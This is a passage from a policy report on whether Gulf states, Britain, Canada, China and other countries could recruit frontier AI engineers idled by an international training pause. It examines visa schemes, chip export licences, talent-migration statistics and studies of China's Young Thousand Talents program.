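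Much of the unmet demand is for ordinary commercial work. In May 2026 Dubai's crown prince gave the private sector two years to adopt AI agents, software that plans and acts with little supervision. Al Jaafari (2026) argues in *The missing piece in Dubai's AI strategy is talent* that companies will need experienced engineers to decide what an agent may do, when it must refer a decision to a person and who is responsible for its mistakes. He says such engineers are among the hardest people to hire in the region. Al Jaafari runs an AI company, so he is not a neutral observer. Nearly all of this work would be permitted during a training pause, but it would make poor use of someone whose main skill is running very large training jobs.

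### Chips that need an American licence

For an engineer who wants to keep training large models, computing power may matter more than any of these benefits. Since October 2023, American rules have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to both countries. The US government became more willing to grant licences in 2025. That November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

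Thirty-five thousand chips is a large number for a state laboratory. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, which is an underestimate, together they would reach the draft agreement's ceiling in about eight hours. A Gulf state with those chips and a few dozen idled engineers would have most of what it needs for a breakout.

The licences are also the weakest part of the offer. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh needs US licences for new chips, replacements and expansion, and Washington could stop issuing them if American companies had stopped training. An engineer who moved for the computing power would be taking that risk. Gulf laboratories also can't use all the chips in the region, because American companies will run many of them, as on the campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is to be a major user. Those chips may belong to the kind of company that has just stopped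 training.

### Senior posts and a small research community

A state laboratory can also offer authority. A researcher who was one of several hundred people working on an American model could lead a whole program in the Gulf and choose the team. That might appeal strongly to someone whose work had stopped because of the pause, but they would have few experienced people nearby to hire.

The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts what it calls top AI authors and inventors, using the company Zeki's records of research, data and models. In 2025 the UAE had 3,090 and Saudi Arabia 3,430, against 31,450 in Canada and 220,520 in the United States. The UAE had 28 per 100,000 people, slightly more than France, but the absolute number matters more for a training team, which needs specialists in chips, data and software at the same time. A state laboratory that wanted an experienced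 team would have to recruit most of it from abroad.

### The ranking that puts the UAE second

In June 2026 the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National reported that the UAE ranked second in the world for net AI talent migration (Jassem, 2026, *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers*). That article and Khaleej Times' *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026* both draw on Stanford HAI, whose chart uses LinkedIn data. In 2025 Luxembourg gained 5.23 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members, the UAE 4.40, Australia 1.79, Saudi Arabia 1.77 and the United States 1.22.

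The UAE has been near the top for some time. *UAE ranks third globally in attracting AI talent* (Obeidat, 2024) reported a rate of 1.48 from an earlier edition, so the rate has roughly tripled. The size of the rise is uncertain because a second chart in the 2026 edition, also for 2025, gives 6.52 for the UAE and 7.76 for Luxembourg, with no explanation of why the two charts differ. The UAE is second in both.

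*LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI policy site, explains how this kind of figure is calculated. LinkedIn counts members as AI workers if they list AI engineering skills, such as machine learning or computer vision, or hold an AI job, such as data scientist. When one of them changes their profile location from Paris to Dubai, LinkedIn records a migration. The rate is the number of AI workers arriving minus the number leaving, per 10,000 of all LinkedIn members in the country.

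Under this formula, a small country can rank high with a modest net gain. Stanford HAI's figures imply a UAE population of about 10.9 million. The UAE's rate of 4.40 would mean a net gain of about 4,800 people if every resident had a LinkedIn profile, and less if fewer did. The much lower American rate would mean a gain of more than 20,000 even if only half of Americans had profiles.

Second, the measure has no threshold for skill or experience. A bank's data scientist and an engineer who has run a frontier training job each count once, based on their own descriptions of their skills. The roughly 5,000 technical staff of the leading AI companies would be a very small share of the people LinkedIn counts worldwide. Whether the UAE had attracted none of them or a hundred would barely affect its second-place ranking.

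Zeki's narrower data, reported by Stanford HAI, show a 2025 net flow of 2.58 authors and inventors for the UAE, 3.08 for Saudi Arabia and 26.00 for the United States, as a twelve-month rolling average. If these are monthly averages, as the label suggests, they come to about 31, 37 and 312 people over the year. Multiplying each by 12 gives almost exactly a whole number, which supports that reading. Zeki probably misses recent movers who have not yet published from a new address, and it does not identify talent in China. Even so, the UAE's gain of about 31 researchers is much less impressive than second place in the world suggests, and Zeki's category is still far broader than frontier AI engineers.

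The UAE's share of AI workers also grew 121% between 2019 and 2025, the fastest rise in Stanford HAI's sample, but from a low base. The UAE is still outside the top 15 countries by that share, and in 2025 AI hiring there outpaced overall hiring by about the same margin as in the United States.

### Arrivals after the attacks of 2026

All of these figures stop at 2025. In 2026 Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE during its war with the United States, and regional security went from a background worry to a practical one for most foreign staff. Osmonbekov reports that the expatriate community has grown even since the attacks. That is some evidence that people still want to go, but it covers every occupation, and there is no published count of AI engineers alone.

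Haider says that during periods of regional uncertainty, several companies kept their offers to new hires open but changed the timetable. Some postponed start dates by one to three months while they arranged visas and housing. Others put recruits on a temporary payroll, or hired them through an intermediary that acts as the legal employer, so that they could start work at home and move later. Haider says a growing number of firms now do this deliberately.

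An engineer idled by the pause who has a family might accept such an arrangement but refuse an immediate move to Abu Dhabi. A count of arrivals would not include this hire, just as it would not include people who took the jobs that Qiming recruiters offered outside China.

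## What do the UK, Canada and other countries offer?

A state laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can hire an engineer directly. Britain, Canada and France mostly leave the hiring to universities and companies, and their governments try to make the move easier with visas, grants and officials who deal with the paperwork. Unlike the Gulf states, they can also offer a normal path to citizenship.

### Britain's Global Talent visa

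The UK's Global Talent visa admits researchers, artists and people in digital technology for up to five years at a time and lets them change jobs freely. According to the University of Oxford's *Overview of the Global Talent visa*, applicants first ask one of six approved bodies to endorse them as leaders or potential leaders in their field, then apply to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for the visa. Winners of certain prizes can skip the endorsement, according to the British Academy's *Global Talent visas* page, but the Home Office makes the final decision in every case.

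Researchers who have accepted a senior post at an approved university or institute normally get their endorsement within a week, and others wait about five weeks. A frontier AI engineer from a company would more likely use the digital technology route, which requires no job offer. An idled engineer could apply from San Francisco while still on the payroll and look for a British employer afterwards. Evidence might be harder to provide, since much of an engineer's work is confidential. For senior engineers, a published credit and letters from well-known colleagues would probably be enough.

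The visa costs £766, according to the government's guide *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, and the healthcare surcharge adds £1,035 a year for each adult. For the full five years, an engineer applying alone would pay £5,941 in advance, and a couple £11,882. After the endorsement, an applicant outside the UK usually waits three weeks for a decision.

Those sums are small for someone on a frontier company's salary but matter to a postdoctoral researcher. *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (Times Higher Education, 2026) cites research suggesting that the UK visa is the most expensive among leading science nations. In January 2026 the Treasury promised refunds to "select trailblazers in deep tech sectors" and to people joining the most promising companies in priority sectors (Bloomberg, *UK Seeks to Ease Global Talent Visas as Reeves Heads to Davos*, 2026).

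Holders can apply to settle permanently after three or five years, depending on their field and how they applied. The fee for settlement has been £3,226 since April 2026, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. Applicants will need better English from March 2027, and the government wants to change how long migrants must wait to settle. In March, Clyde & Co's *UK Immigration Update* (2026) described the new waiting periods as unlikely to become law before autumn 2026.

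Britain has also widened the visa's route for people on funded research projects. More than 12,500 people from over 130 countries have used that route, according to Bionow's *Global Talent Visa expanded to innovative research businesses*. Until 2026 the hosts were mainly universities and research institutes, but in August the government added over 100 companies, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover, according to UKTN's *UK Global Talent visa further expanded for researchers* (2026). The change could help an engineer who wanted to apply AI to drug discovery, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would still permit.

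### Officials who look for AI candidates

The British government launched its Global Talent Taskforce in June 2025. McDougall (2026) announced in a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Industrial Strategy and Global Talent Taskforce*, that the government would double the taskforce's resources and bring in private headhunters. The taskforce can also refer promising firms for a faster licence to sponsor foreign staff. Its candidates include investors and company founders as well as researchers. Its advertisement for account managers describes support for "a small number of globally mobile individuals". McDougall does not say how many people the taskforce had helped to move.

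Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, also has an "AI sourcing function" designed to work like a top search firm, according to its progress report *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The department staffed it with recruiters from organizations such as X and Google DeepMind. The team has expanded the technical staff of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers, to more than 100, including former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

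The institute's hiring is the best evidence that a democratic government can recruit from the companies that train the most capable models. DSIT doesn't say how many of the 100 came from those companies or how many had worked on training, and a former OpenAI employee may have worked on policy or security. Not all of them were recruited from abroad, either. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, was already working in London for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there. But the institute did persuade people to leave companies that were still training models and paying very well. Its main work, testing models for safety, would stay lawful under the draft agreement, so a pause would probably make hiring easier without eliminating the jobs.

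Britain's fastest visa offer is for companies funded by Sovereign AI, a government unit with up to £500 million to back British AI firms. *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the government will pay for up to ten visas per company and promises decisions within one working day. The firm estimates the saving at £3,000 to £14,000 a person. The speed and number of visas matter more than the saving, since ten would be enough to bring over a small team that had already worked together.

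Some people find the British offer hard to use. *Britain Gets Talent* (Sanders, Katz and Silvary, 2026) describes a week-long review by civil servants of the taskforce's online presence. The civil servants found that information was scattered over many sites and that some users had reported feeling unwelcome, though the paper doesn't give the number of complaints. An engineer with an account manager would hardly notice these problems, but a less prominent one whom no official had contacted might give up and accept an offer from elsewhere.

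### The Global Talent Fund's eighteen recruits

The UK's £54 million Global Talent Fund pays institutions, which then choose whom to recruit. According to its *Global Talent Fund* page, UKRI, the national research funding agency, picked twelve research organizations with a strong record of winning international funding and hiring foreign researchers, and gave each an equal share for five years. They can spend the money on research, relocation and visas in any of eight sectors, from clean energy to the creative industries. The University of Bath received £4.35 million.

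According to UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*, the fund is meant to attract 60 to 80 people, including the members of each lead researcher's team. That works out at £675,000 to £900,000 a person over the life of the grants. This is a lot of money for an academic laboratory, but an AI company could spend as much on one engineer in a year.

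Segye Ilbo reported in October 2026 that the fund had secured 18 researchers by August. Government announcements support the number but show that the fund had reached it by 5 June. The press release from that day, *More leading researchers brought to the UK*, named ten new recruits in addition to the eight announced earlier, and confirmed that all twelve institutions had recruited someone. The first eight came in two groups of four, the first named in Times Higher Education's *Talent race 'wide open', say US researchers heading to UK* (2025) and the second in its January article. These are lead researchers, so the number of people who have moved could be larger if their teams are counted.

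None of the 18 is a frontier AI engineer. Eleven work in the life sciences, including six who study the brain or psychiatric illness. Two work on energy and two on physics. The other three are computing researchers: Dong Ma, Katie Seaborn and Markus Tatzgern. Seaborn studies how people interact with computers and how they can resist online deception, according to the government's *Talent success stories* page. Tatzgern works on extended reality. A few others use AI as a tool, such as Bryony DuPont, who applies it to energy systems. Every former employer named in the announcements is a university or research institute, and at least eight of them are American.

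The figure of 18 is almost no evidence about Britain's ability to attract idled engineers, and it doesn't mean that the fund has failed, because the government never designed the fund to hire from AI companies. The June press release lists AI as one of several fields it supports. *UK Launches Global Talent Drive to Attract World-Leading Researchers and Innovators*, which announced the fund, also mentions a more relevant £25 million for leading AI researchers.

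### Canada's employers, open permits and research chairs

Under Canada's Global Talent Stream, which opened in 2017, a company asks the federal employment department for permission to hire a foreigner. It doesn't have to advertise the job to Canadians first. In return, it commits to a plan to create jobs, train local workers or provide a similar benefit. One category covers listed occupations, such as software engineers and data scientists. The other covers people with unusual skills, and a designated partner organization has to refer the company.

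The employer pays C$1,000 for each position. The department aims to decide within ten working days, and the immigration department then aims to process the worker's permit in about two weeks, though cases can take longer. The stream would suit an idled engineer who already had an offer from a company in Toronto or Montreal, but not one who wanted to move before choosing an employer.

In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits of up to three years to people in the United States on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. Applicants didn't need a Canadian job, could work for almost any employer and could bring their families. The program reached its cap of 10,000 applications within two days. That shows strong demand for the option of moving to Canada, but not how many applicants intended to move, because an H-1B holder could get the permit as insurance and stay in the United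 States.

Canada's November 2025 federal budget promised another accelerated pathway for H-1B holders. A permit like the 2023 one would probably help more during a pause than the Global Talent Stream, because an engineer could move to Canada before any company there had decided how many people it could still use. China's K visa has the same advantage.

Canada has put much more money into academics. *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline* (Riehl, 2026) reports the first results of the Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative, a C$1.7 billion program. In August 2026 the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, announced 64 recruits who will receive C$504 million over eight years. That averages about C$7.9 million each, or just under C$1 million a year. In pounds, the eight-year average is roughly what Bath received from the British fund for all its recruits.

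Forty-eight of the 64 came from the United States, four from Britain, two from China and one each from ten other countries. The government aimed to attract 100 researchers and reached nearly two thirds of that target after one round. Riehl describes them all as academics, in fields including health, the environment and AI, and identifies none as having trained a frontier model. Some of the AI researchers may have useful related experience, but they are taking university chairs, and few universities can pay for a large training run even when one is legal.

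### France, Singapore and other countries

France's Choose France for Science also recruits academics. It pays up to half the cost of a project, which can include doctoral students, equipment and the running of a laboratory. The government has set aside €100 million. It announced 33 recipients in February 2026, and by the end of May there were more than 60. One of them, according to Segye Ilbo, is Jason Fridley, an ecologist who left Clemson University in South Carolina to study invasive trees in Amiens.

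Singapore selects people by salary, which suits AI engineers much better. Holders of its Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass, or ONE Pass, can work for several companies at once, start their own or sit on boards, and they don't need a new visa when they change employers. The usual threshold is a salary of S$30,000 a month, or about US$280,000 a year. An applicant can meet it with recent pay from a large foreign company, so a job in Singapore isn't always necessary. The pay has to come from the past year, so an idled engineer would do well to apply early.

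From 28 January 2027, Singapore will also accept applications for an AI and technology track. The threshold stays at S$30,000, but only S$22,500 must be fixed cash pay, and the rest can be vested stock options or shares. This fits how AI companies pay and helps start-ups that can't match large companies' salaries, although shares in AI companies might lose much of their value in a pause.

The number of people holding Singapore's ONE Pass rose from about 3,600 at the end of 2023 to 8,500 at the end of 2025. They are high earners in every field, and some presumably lived in Singapore already. Oliver Jay, who holds the pass, is the only person from a frontier AI company whom Segye Ilbo names among the recruits to these countries. He is an executive, a managing director at OpenAI responsible for international strategy and operations.

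Japan and South Korea also select partly by pay. Japan's J-Skip visa, introduced in 2023, is for researchers and engineers who earn at least 20 million yen a year (roughly $130,000) and have either a master's degree or ten years' experience. They can apply for permanent residence after one year, much sooner than in Britain. They need a Japanese employer, but another visa, J-Find, gives recent graduates of top-ranked universities up to two years to look for work. South Korea's Top-Tier visa, introduced in 2025, gives residence to highly paid engineers in advanced industries. Applicants need a degree from a leading university and experience at a major company, so an engineer without a graduate degree would be better off applying to Japan.

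The European Union mostly funds researchers. Its Choose Europe initiative, announced in May 2025, set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027. Part of the money goes through the European Research Council, which awards large grants on scientific merit. The council now offers up to €2 million extra to winners who move to Europe, twice the earlier amount. Researchers must have a European host institution. Engineers joining a company can use the EU Blue Card, a residence permit for skilled workers, but they need an offer for a job lasting at least six months.

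Several of the schemes have published a figure for people:

| Scheme | Sum | Is a job offer needed? | People so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent visa, funded-research route | No grant; £766 fee and yearly surcharge | Yes, or a place on a funded project | Over 12,500 |
| UK Global Talent Fund | £54 million | Yes, from one of 12 institutions | 18 lead researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million in the 2025 spending review | Yes, the institute is the employer | Over 100 technical staff |
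| Canada's permit for H-1B holders, 2023 | No grant | No | 10,000 applications |
| Canada's Global Impact+ | C$1.7 billion, of which C$504 million is for the first round | Yes, a university chair | 64 |
| Choose France for Science | €100 million, for up to half of each project | Yes, a French host | Over 60 selected |
| Singapore's ONE Pass | No grant; S$30,000 monthly salary | Not always | 8,500 holders |

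The figures in the last column measure different things. The Canadian figure counts applications, the French figure counts people selected, and the British institute's figure counts staff, some of whom were already in London. The two largest totals, for Britain's visa and Canada's permit, don't show how many of the people work on AI. The British institute is the only employer in the table known to have hired people from frontier AI companies.

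### How American rules help

Many of the academics had reasons to leave the United States that had little to do with visas. Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut research funding and restricted what some universities can study. Armin Raznahan, a psychiatrist moving from the US National Institute of Mental Health to Oxford, told Times Higher Education that it had become "exceptionally hard" to predict conditions there. He also wanted to be near his family. Sven Truckenbrodt, a neurobiologist who moved from California to Cambridge, said disruption in the US played some part in his decision but other factors mattered more. Their experiences are weak evidence about engineers at private companies, who don't depend on federal grants.

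Visa rules affect those engineers more directly. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications, which had previously cost employers a few thousand dollars. *Rachel Reeves' immigration balancing act* (Eaton, 2026) describes how Reeves, Britain's chancellor, treated the fee as an opportunity and went to Davos with an offer to refund British visa fees. Her government was taking a tough line on immigration in general at the time, which may be one reason the refunds were limited to a few groups.

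The $100,000 H-1B fee probably does less to help Britain and Canada recruit frontier AI engineers than younger researchers. It applies mainly to people hired from abroad, and engineers already in the United States can generally renew a visa or change employers without it. A leading AI company could also easily afford the fee for someone it badly wanted, while a university or small start-up might not. In 2026 the US government also began to weight the H-1B lottery toward higher-paid applicants. The order originally set the fee for only twelve months, with a possible extension, so other countries could not count on it as a permanent advantage.

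An H-1B worker who loses a job in the United States has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An employer must keep paying an H-1B worker who has no work to do until it ends the employment. In a training pause, a company with no work for a foreign engineer on an H-1B would therefore have to choose between paying the engineer to be idle and dismissing them, which would start the 60 days. If several companies dismissed people at once, the engineers would be competing for the remaining jobs during that period.

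The standard route to Britain's Global Talent visa would take a researcher about five weeks for the endorsement and three for the visa, or about 56 of the 60 days. The fast-track route would take about four weeks, and a company backed by Sovereign AI could get an answer in a day. Canada's open work permit could also have worked for these engineers, but in 2023 its places filled before most of them would have received a dismissal letter.

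Citizens and permanent residents don't face this deadline, and they may make up a large share of senior staff. For engineers who do face it, the $100,000 fee could matter more after they leave than before. If the fee were still in force when the pause ended, an American company might have to pay it to rehire an engineer who had moved to Toronto and no longer held a valid visa. A large company would probably pay for its best people, but other engineers who took a job abroad to get through the pause might end up staying permanently.

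## Do these programs move AI researchers?

Canada can name 64 academics who accepted its research chairs, and Britain has 18 lead researchers from its Global Talent Fund. Neither government has shown how many of them would have moved without the money, so these totals may overstate how many people the programs recruited.

Some studies trace where large groups of AI researchers earned their degrees and where they work now, which measures their movement but doesn't explain it. Others compare scientists who accepted a Chinese award with similar scientists who did not. These comparisons are better evidence about causes, but they cover academic scientists, mostly postdocs, and few of these scientists resemble frontier AI engineers.

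### Where conference authors work

The largest tracing study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a think tank. It covers NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors, about 40%, from their first degree to their current employer. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, the NeurIPS submission website, where researchers enter their own details. AI tools helped process the data, and people checked the results.

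The study defines origin by first degree, so a researcher with a bachelor's degree from a Chinese university counts as Chinese-origin regardless of citizenship. The table compares its results with 2022 results from an earlier project by the think tank MacroPolo. The numbers of researchers traced come from *The two-horse AI talent race* in the Hindustan Times.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers traced | 3,153 | 10,280 |
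| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each American-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

About half of China's gain came from growth in the number of Chinese-origin researchers. If they had worked in China at the 2022 rate, that growth alone would have raised China's share from 27% to about 34%. The rest of the rise, to 41%, came from a larger share of them working in China. A recruitment program could have influenced only this second half, and only the part due to people returning from abroad.

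The 30-to-1 ratio in the last row compares Chinese-origin researchers who work in America with American-origin researchers who work in China. Some press reports presented it as a rate of return. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States, only one made the reverse move to China. The Straits Times wrote that one "made the opposite journey", which readers could easily take the same way. But the ratio leaves out someone who graduated in Beijing, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and went home. That person is counted among the 69% who work in China, together with people who never left.

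About 1,800 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample work outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, the ratio would imply only about 60 American-origin researchers in China, and some of those are probably Chinese citizens who went to an American college and then returned. According to Hindustan Times, 97% of the researchers working in China took their first degree there, which leaves little more than 100 who took it anywhere else. China's programs have therefore attracted very few AI researchers who were not educated in China.

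Ma and Yang report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures do not measure moves during 2025. The sample contains 5,903 people with a Chinese first degree and about 4,170 people who work in China, and the difference is almost exactly the reported loss. That loss built up over whole careers, and some of these people left China 20 years ago.

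The comparison with 2022 has some weaknesses. The earlier project drew a random sample, whereas the new one depends on authors who kept a full profile online. If students at Chinese universities fill in their profiles more carefully than engineers at American companies, part of China's gain comes from the method. The number of NeurIPS authors also grew from 9,617 to 25,677 in three years, so the 2025 group is less select. The published 2022 figures also disagree. Ma and Yang put the American share at 46% and the Chinese share at 27%, but an earlier Carnegie article has 42% and 28%. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the project recorded both where a researcher worked and where the employer had its headquarters, which may explain the difference. These weaknesses could account for some of the 12-point fall in the American share, but they don't seem large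 enough to account for all of it.

### Few leave America, and more never go

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with a random sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked up those 100 researchers six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

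Because the sample has only 100 people, the true rate of staying could be anywhere from about 79% to 92% from sampling error alone. The method could also overstate the rate slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang chose the 100 by the country where the institution has its headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed. Even so, the result is close to the long-run rate for Chinese graduates of American doctoral programs, and it covers the years of the China Initiative and Qiming's first bonuses.

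The ten who moved to China were unusually important. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A state that recruited only one engineer in ten could still gain a great deal if that engineer was as important as these.

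America has lost more of the people who would once have arrived as students. The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors, reported in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, found that the share of young Chinese researchers who stayed in China to study and do research rose from 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025. The share who came back from abroad also rose, from 12% to 28%. This second figure seems to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang because the two cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already established in American AI research in 2019, while The Economist's figure includes people who went abroad for any degree and came home soon after finishing it.

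A study of DeepSeek's staff gives a much higher rate of return because it covers only people credited on the company's papers. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution looked at the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers and could establish the careers of 271. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had never held a post outside China. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% were now in China, as were most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States.

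These people all helped write a Chinese company's papers, so it's unsurprising that most live in China. Because the study includes very few of the Chinese researchers who went to America and stayed, 70.3% doesn't estimate the chance that a Chinese engineer in California will return. The finding that longer stays in America did not make return less likely is weak for the same reason, and it rests partly on just 13 people.

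The DeepSeek data are more useful for judging how much China needs returnees. More than half of the authors with known careers trained entirely in China, and the company still produced models close to the frontier. But of the 31 people in the core team, who appear on all seven papers, only ten are known to have spent their whole careers in China. Some of the other 21 may have missing records. If most of them did work abroad, foreign experience is more common in the core team than among DeepSeek's authors in general. Johnston and Zegart also found that the 80 authors with any American affiliation had the most citations, an average of 4,108 each.

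### What the Young Thousand Talents award changed

The best evidence about a program itself concerns the youth track of the Thousand Talents Plan. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful...?*, a paper in the journal Science, studied its first four cohorts, which had 721 awardees according to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*. They analyzed 339 awardees who held foreign doctorates, accepted the award and then did research in China for at least five years, and 73 who turned it down and stayed abroad.

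Scientists who refused offers from China's Young Thousand Talents program had more to give up than those who accepted. According to Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists* (2023), 89% of those who refused already had a faculty post abroad at the time of the offer, against 14% of those who accepted. They published 2.93 papers a year against 2.39, and held research grants averaging £25,300 a year against £3,700. The recruits would still have ranked at around the top 15% of early-career researchers in the United States, according to a press release from the University of Hong Kong, where Wang works, but people in the top 10% were less likely to accept an offer (HKU, 2023). Most recruits were postdocs who were able to run a laboratory but had no money to start one.

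This pattern is the most useful result for thinking about a training pause. Before a pause, a senior engineer at a frontier company has a good job and plenty of resources, like the scientists who refused. During a pause, the engineer would keep the salary, at least for a while, but lose the computing power and the project, and so would have something in common with the postdocs who accepted. The comparison is imperfect because postdocs are paid little, while an idled engineer may have large savings.

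Shi and colleagues matched recruits with scientists who had stayed abroad, had earned doctorates in the same field from the same institution at about the same time, and had similar early publication and citation records. After moving, the recruits published 27% more than their matches. They published 144% more papers as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. They published fewer papers as first author, the place that normally goes to the person who did most of the work.

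Most of the gain disappeared when Shi and his co-authors controlled for funding and team size. The program provided both, so this result does not mean it failed. The recruits did better because they had more resources, which is a reason to doubt that the same award would do much for an AI engineer. The gains were largest in fields such as biology and chemistry, where output depends on equipment and large teams. The equivalent for a frontier AI engineer is a frontier training run, which a state that had joined a pause could not lawfully offer.

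*Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reached a less favorable result with a different method, a matched difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in recruits' output after the award with the change in similar scientists' output over the same years. The recruits' output dropped at first and then recovered fully, so over six years the award had no net effect on their own productivity. The paper is a preliminary draft. It may also use different comparison scientists, which could account for much of the gap between zero and 27%.

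The early drop fits other evidence that returning is disruptive. Times Higher Education reports that some recruits struggled to fit back into Chinese academic life. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) cites a study of 1,447 Changjiang Scholars in which local connections seemed to matter more for promotion than time overseas. An idled engineer joining a Chinese company would probably face less disruption, because companies can judge results faster than universities can.

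*Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) comes closest to separating the effect of the award from the effect of moving. It compares funded recruits with scientists who moved to China without the award and with scientists who did not move between countries. The funded recruits published more and received more citations than either group. Selection could explain much of this, because the government gave the awards to people it expected to do well. The paper also found that recruits who ran smaller teams after moving tended to be more productive, which seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' evidence that larger teams helped.

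All three studies measure what scientists did after the move, and none shows how many recruits moved because of the award. Some scientists in *Talent hat* returned to China without an award, so some people need no program to move. The share who moved because of an award would also be hard to work out from national data. *Returning Scientists* found in 2019 that there were no comparable statistics on how many Chinese scientists worked in America and Europe or how many had come back.

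The answer is clearer for non-Chinese researchers. Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that few took part, although the program was open to them. An award that mainly attracts people who speak Chinese and have family and an education in China would reach only some of the California engineers idled by a pause.

### Good jobs and government awards

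Since those awards began, Chinese companies have become able to recruit without much help from the state. When Meta said in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff, Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, quickly booked a trip to Menlo Park, where Meta is based. Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that some of his clients, large Chinese technology companies, let him match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. It also names two senior people who have already moved. Wu Yonghui, a former Google vice president who helped develop the Gemini models, now heads research at ByteDance's AI arm, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist.

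Sun's trip, which private companies were paying for, is a small example of how recruiters might respond to a training pause. Qiming does not publish recipients' names, so Wu and Yao might also have received a government award. But a company that will match an American salary is offering far more than a one-off bonus of a few million yuan, so the bonus seems unlikely to have determined whether people at their level moved.

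Ma gives a similar explanation for the wider trend. In an interview reported in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), he described factors that push researchers out of the United States and others that draw them to China, including a strong domestic industry and pay fairly close to Silicon Valley's. His paper with Yang names easier hiring in China and tighter American visa rules as the two likely reasons more Chinese researchers stay at home. It does not credit any recruitment program. It also does not test the two reasons against each other, so the effect of visas remains a guess.

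The relative numbers also suggest that awards played a minor part. Officials selected about 3,600 people across all of science for the youth track in eight years. The Carnegie sample, which covers two fifths of the authors at one conference, contains about 4,100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who work in China. Most of them probably never left, so a program that pays people to return would not apply to them. The youth program cost less than 0.5% of China's academic research budget, according to Physics World, so it could have been good value even if it had little influence on where AI researchers as a whole live.

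Older evidence from other countries supports this. *Will They Stay or Will They Go?* (2015), a study of foreign graduate students in the United States, identified 18 countries with programs to bring expatriates home. Career plans were the most important factor in whether a student stayed. Students who wanted to work in industry overwhelmingly chose America because they thought it had the best jobs. Sheehan told KrASIA that this was true of AI research until five or ten years ago, but that China now has "lots of opportunities to work at the forefront". Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had stands at NeurIPS to recruit returnees.

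If jobs explain most of the movement, a pause would change it more than any new award could. The 87 people who stayed in America did so between 2019 and 2025, when American AI companies were hiring fast and paying more every year. Nobody has observed what Chinese researchers in the United States do when that work stops. If only American companies paused, Chinese companies would have the jobs, and researchers could return to China at a much higher rate. If China also paused, its companies would have idle engineers and less reason to recruit more.

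These data do not yet reflect some recent changes. Experts cited by IANS point out that most researchers who published in 2025 decided where to study years earlier, before the latest American visa restrictions and funding cuts. China also has new rules that let the government stop citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom. Future figures for researchers who stay in China may therefore include some who wanted to leave.

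### Engineers who do not publish

Studies of conference authors provide little evidence about the people whose work a pause would stop. Hindustan Times notes that the Carnegie sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang think this imbalance affects the results for Europe but not the direction of change in the United States and China. Even if they are right about the direction, the sample could be a poor guide to the staff of a few closed laboratories.

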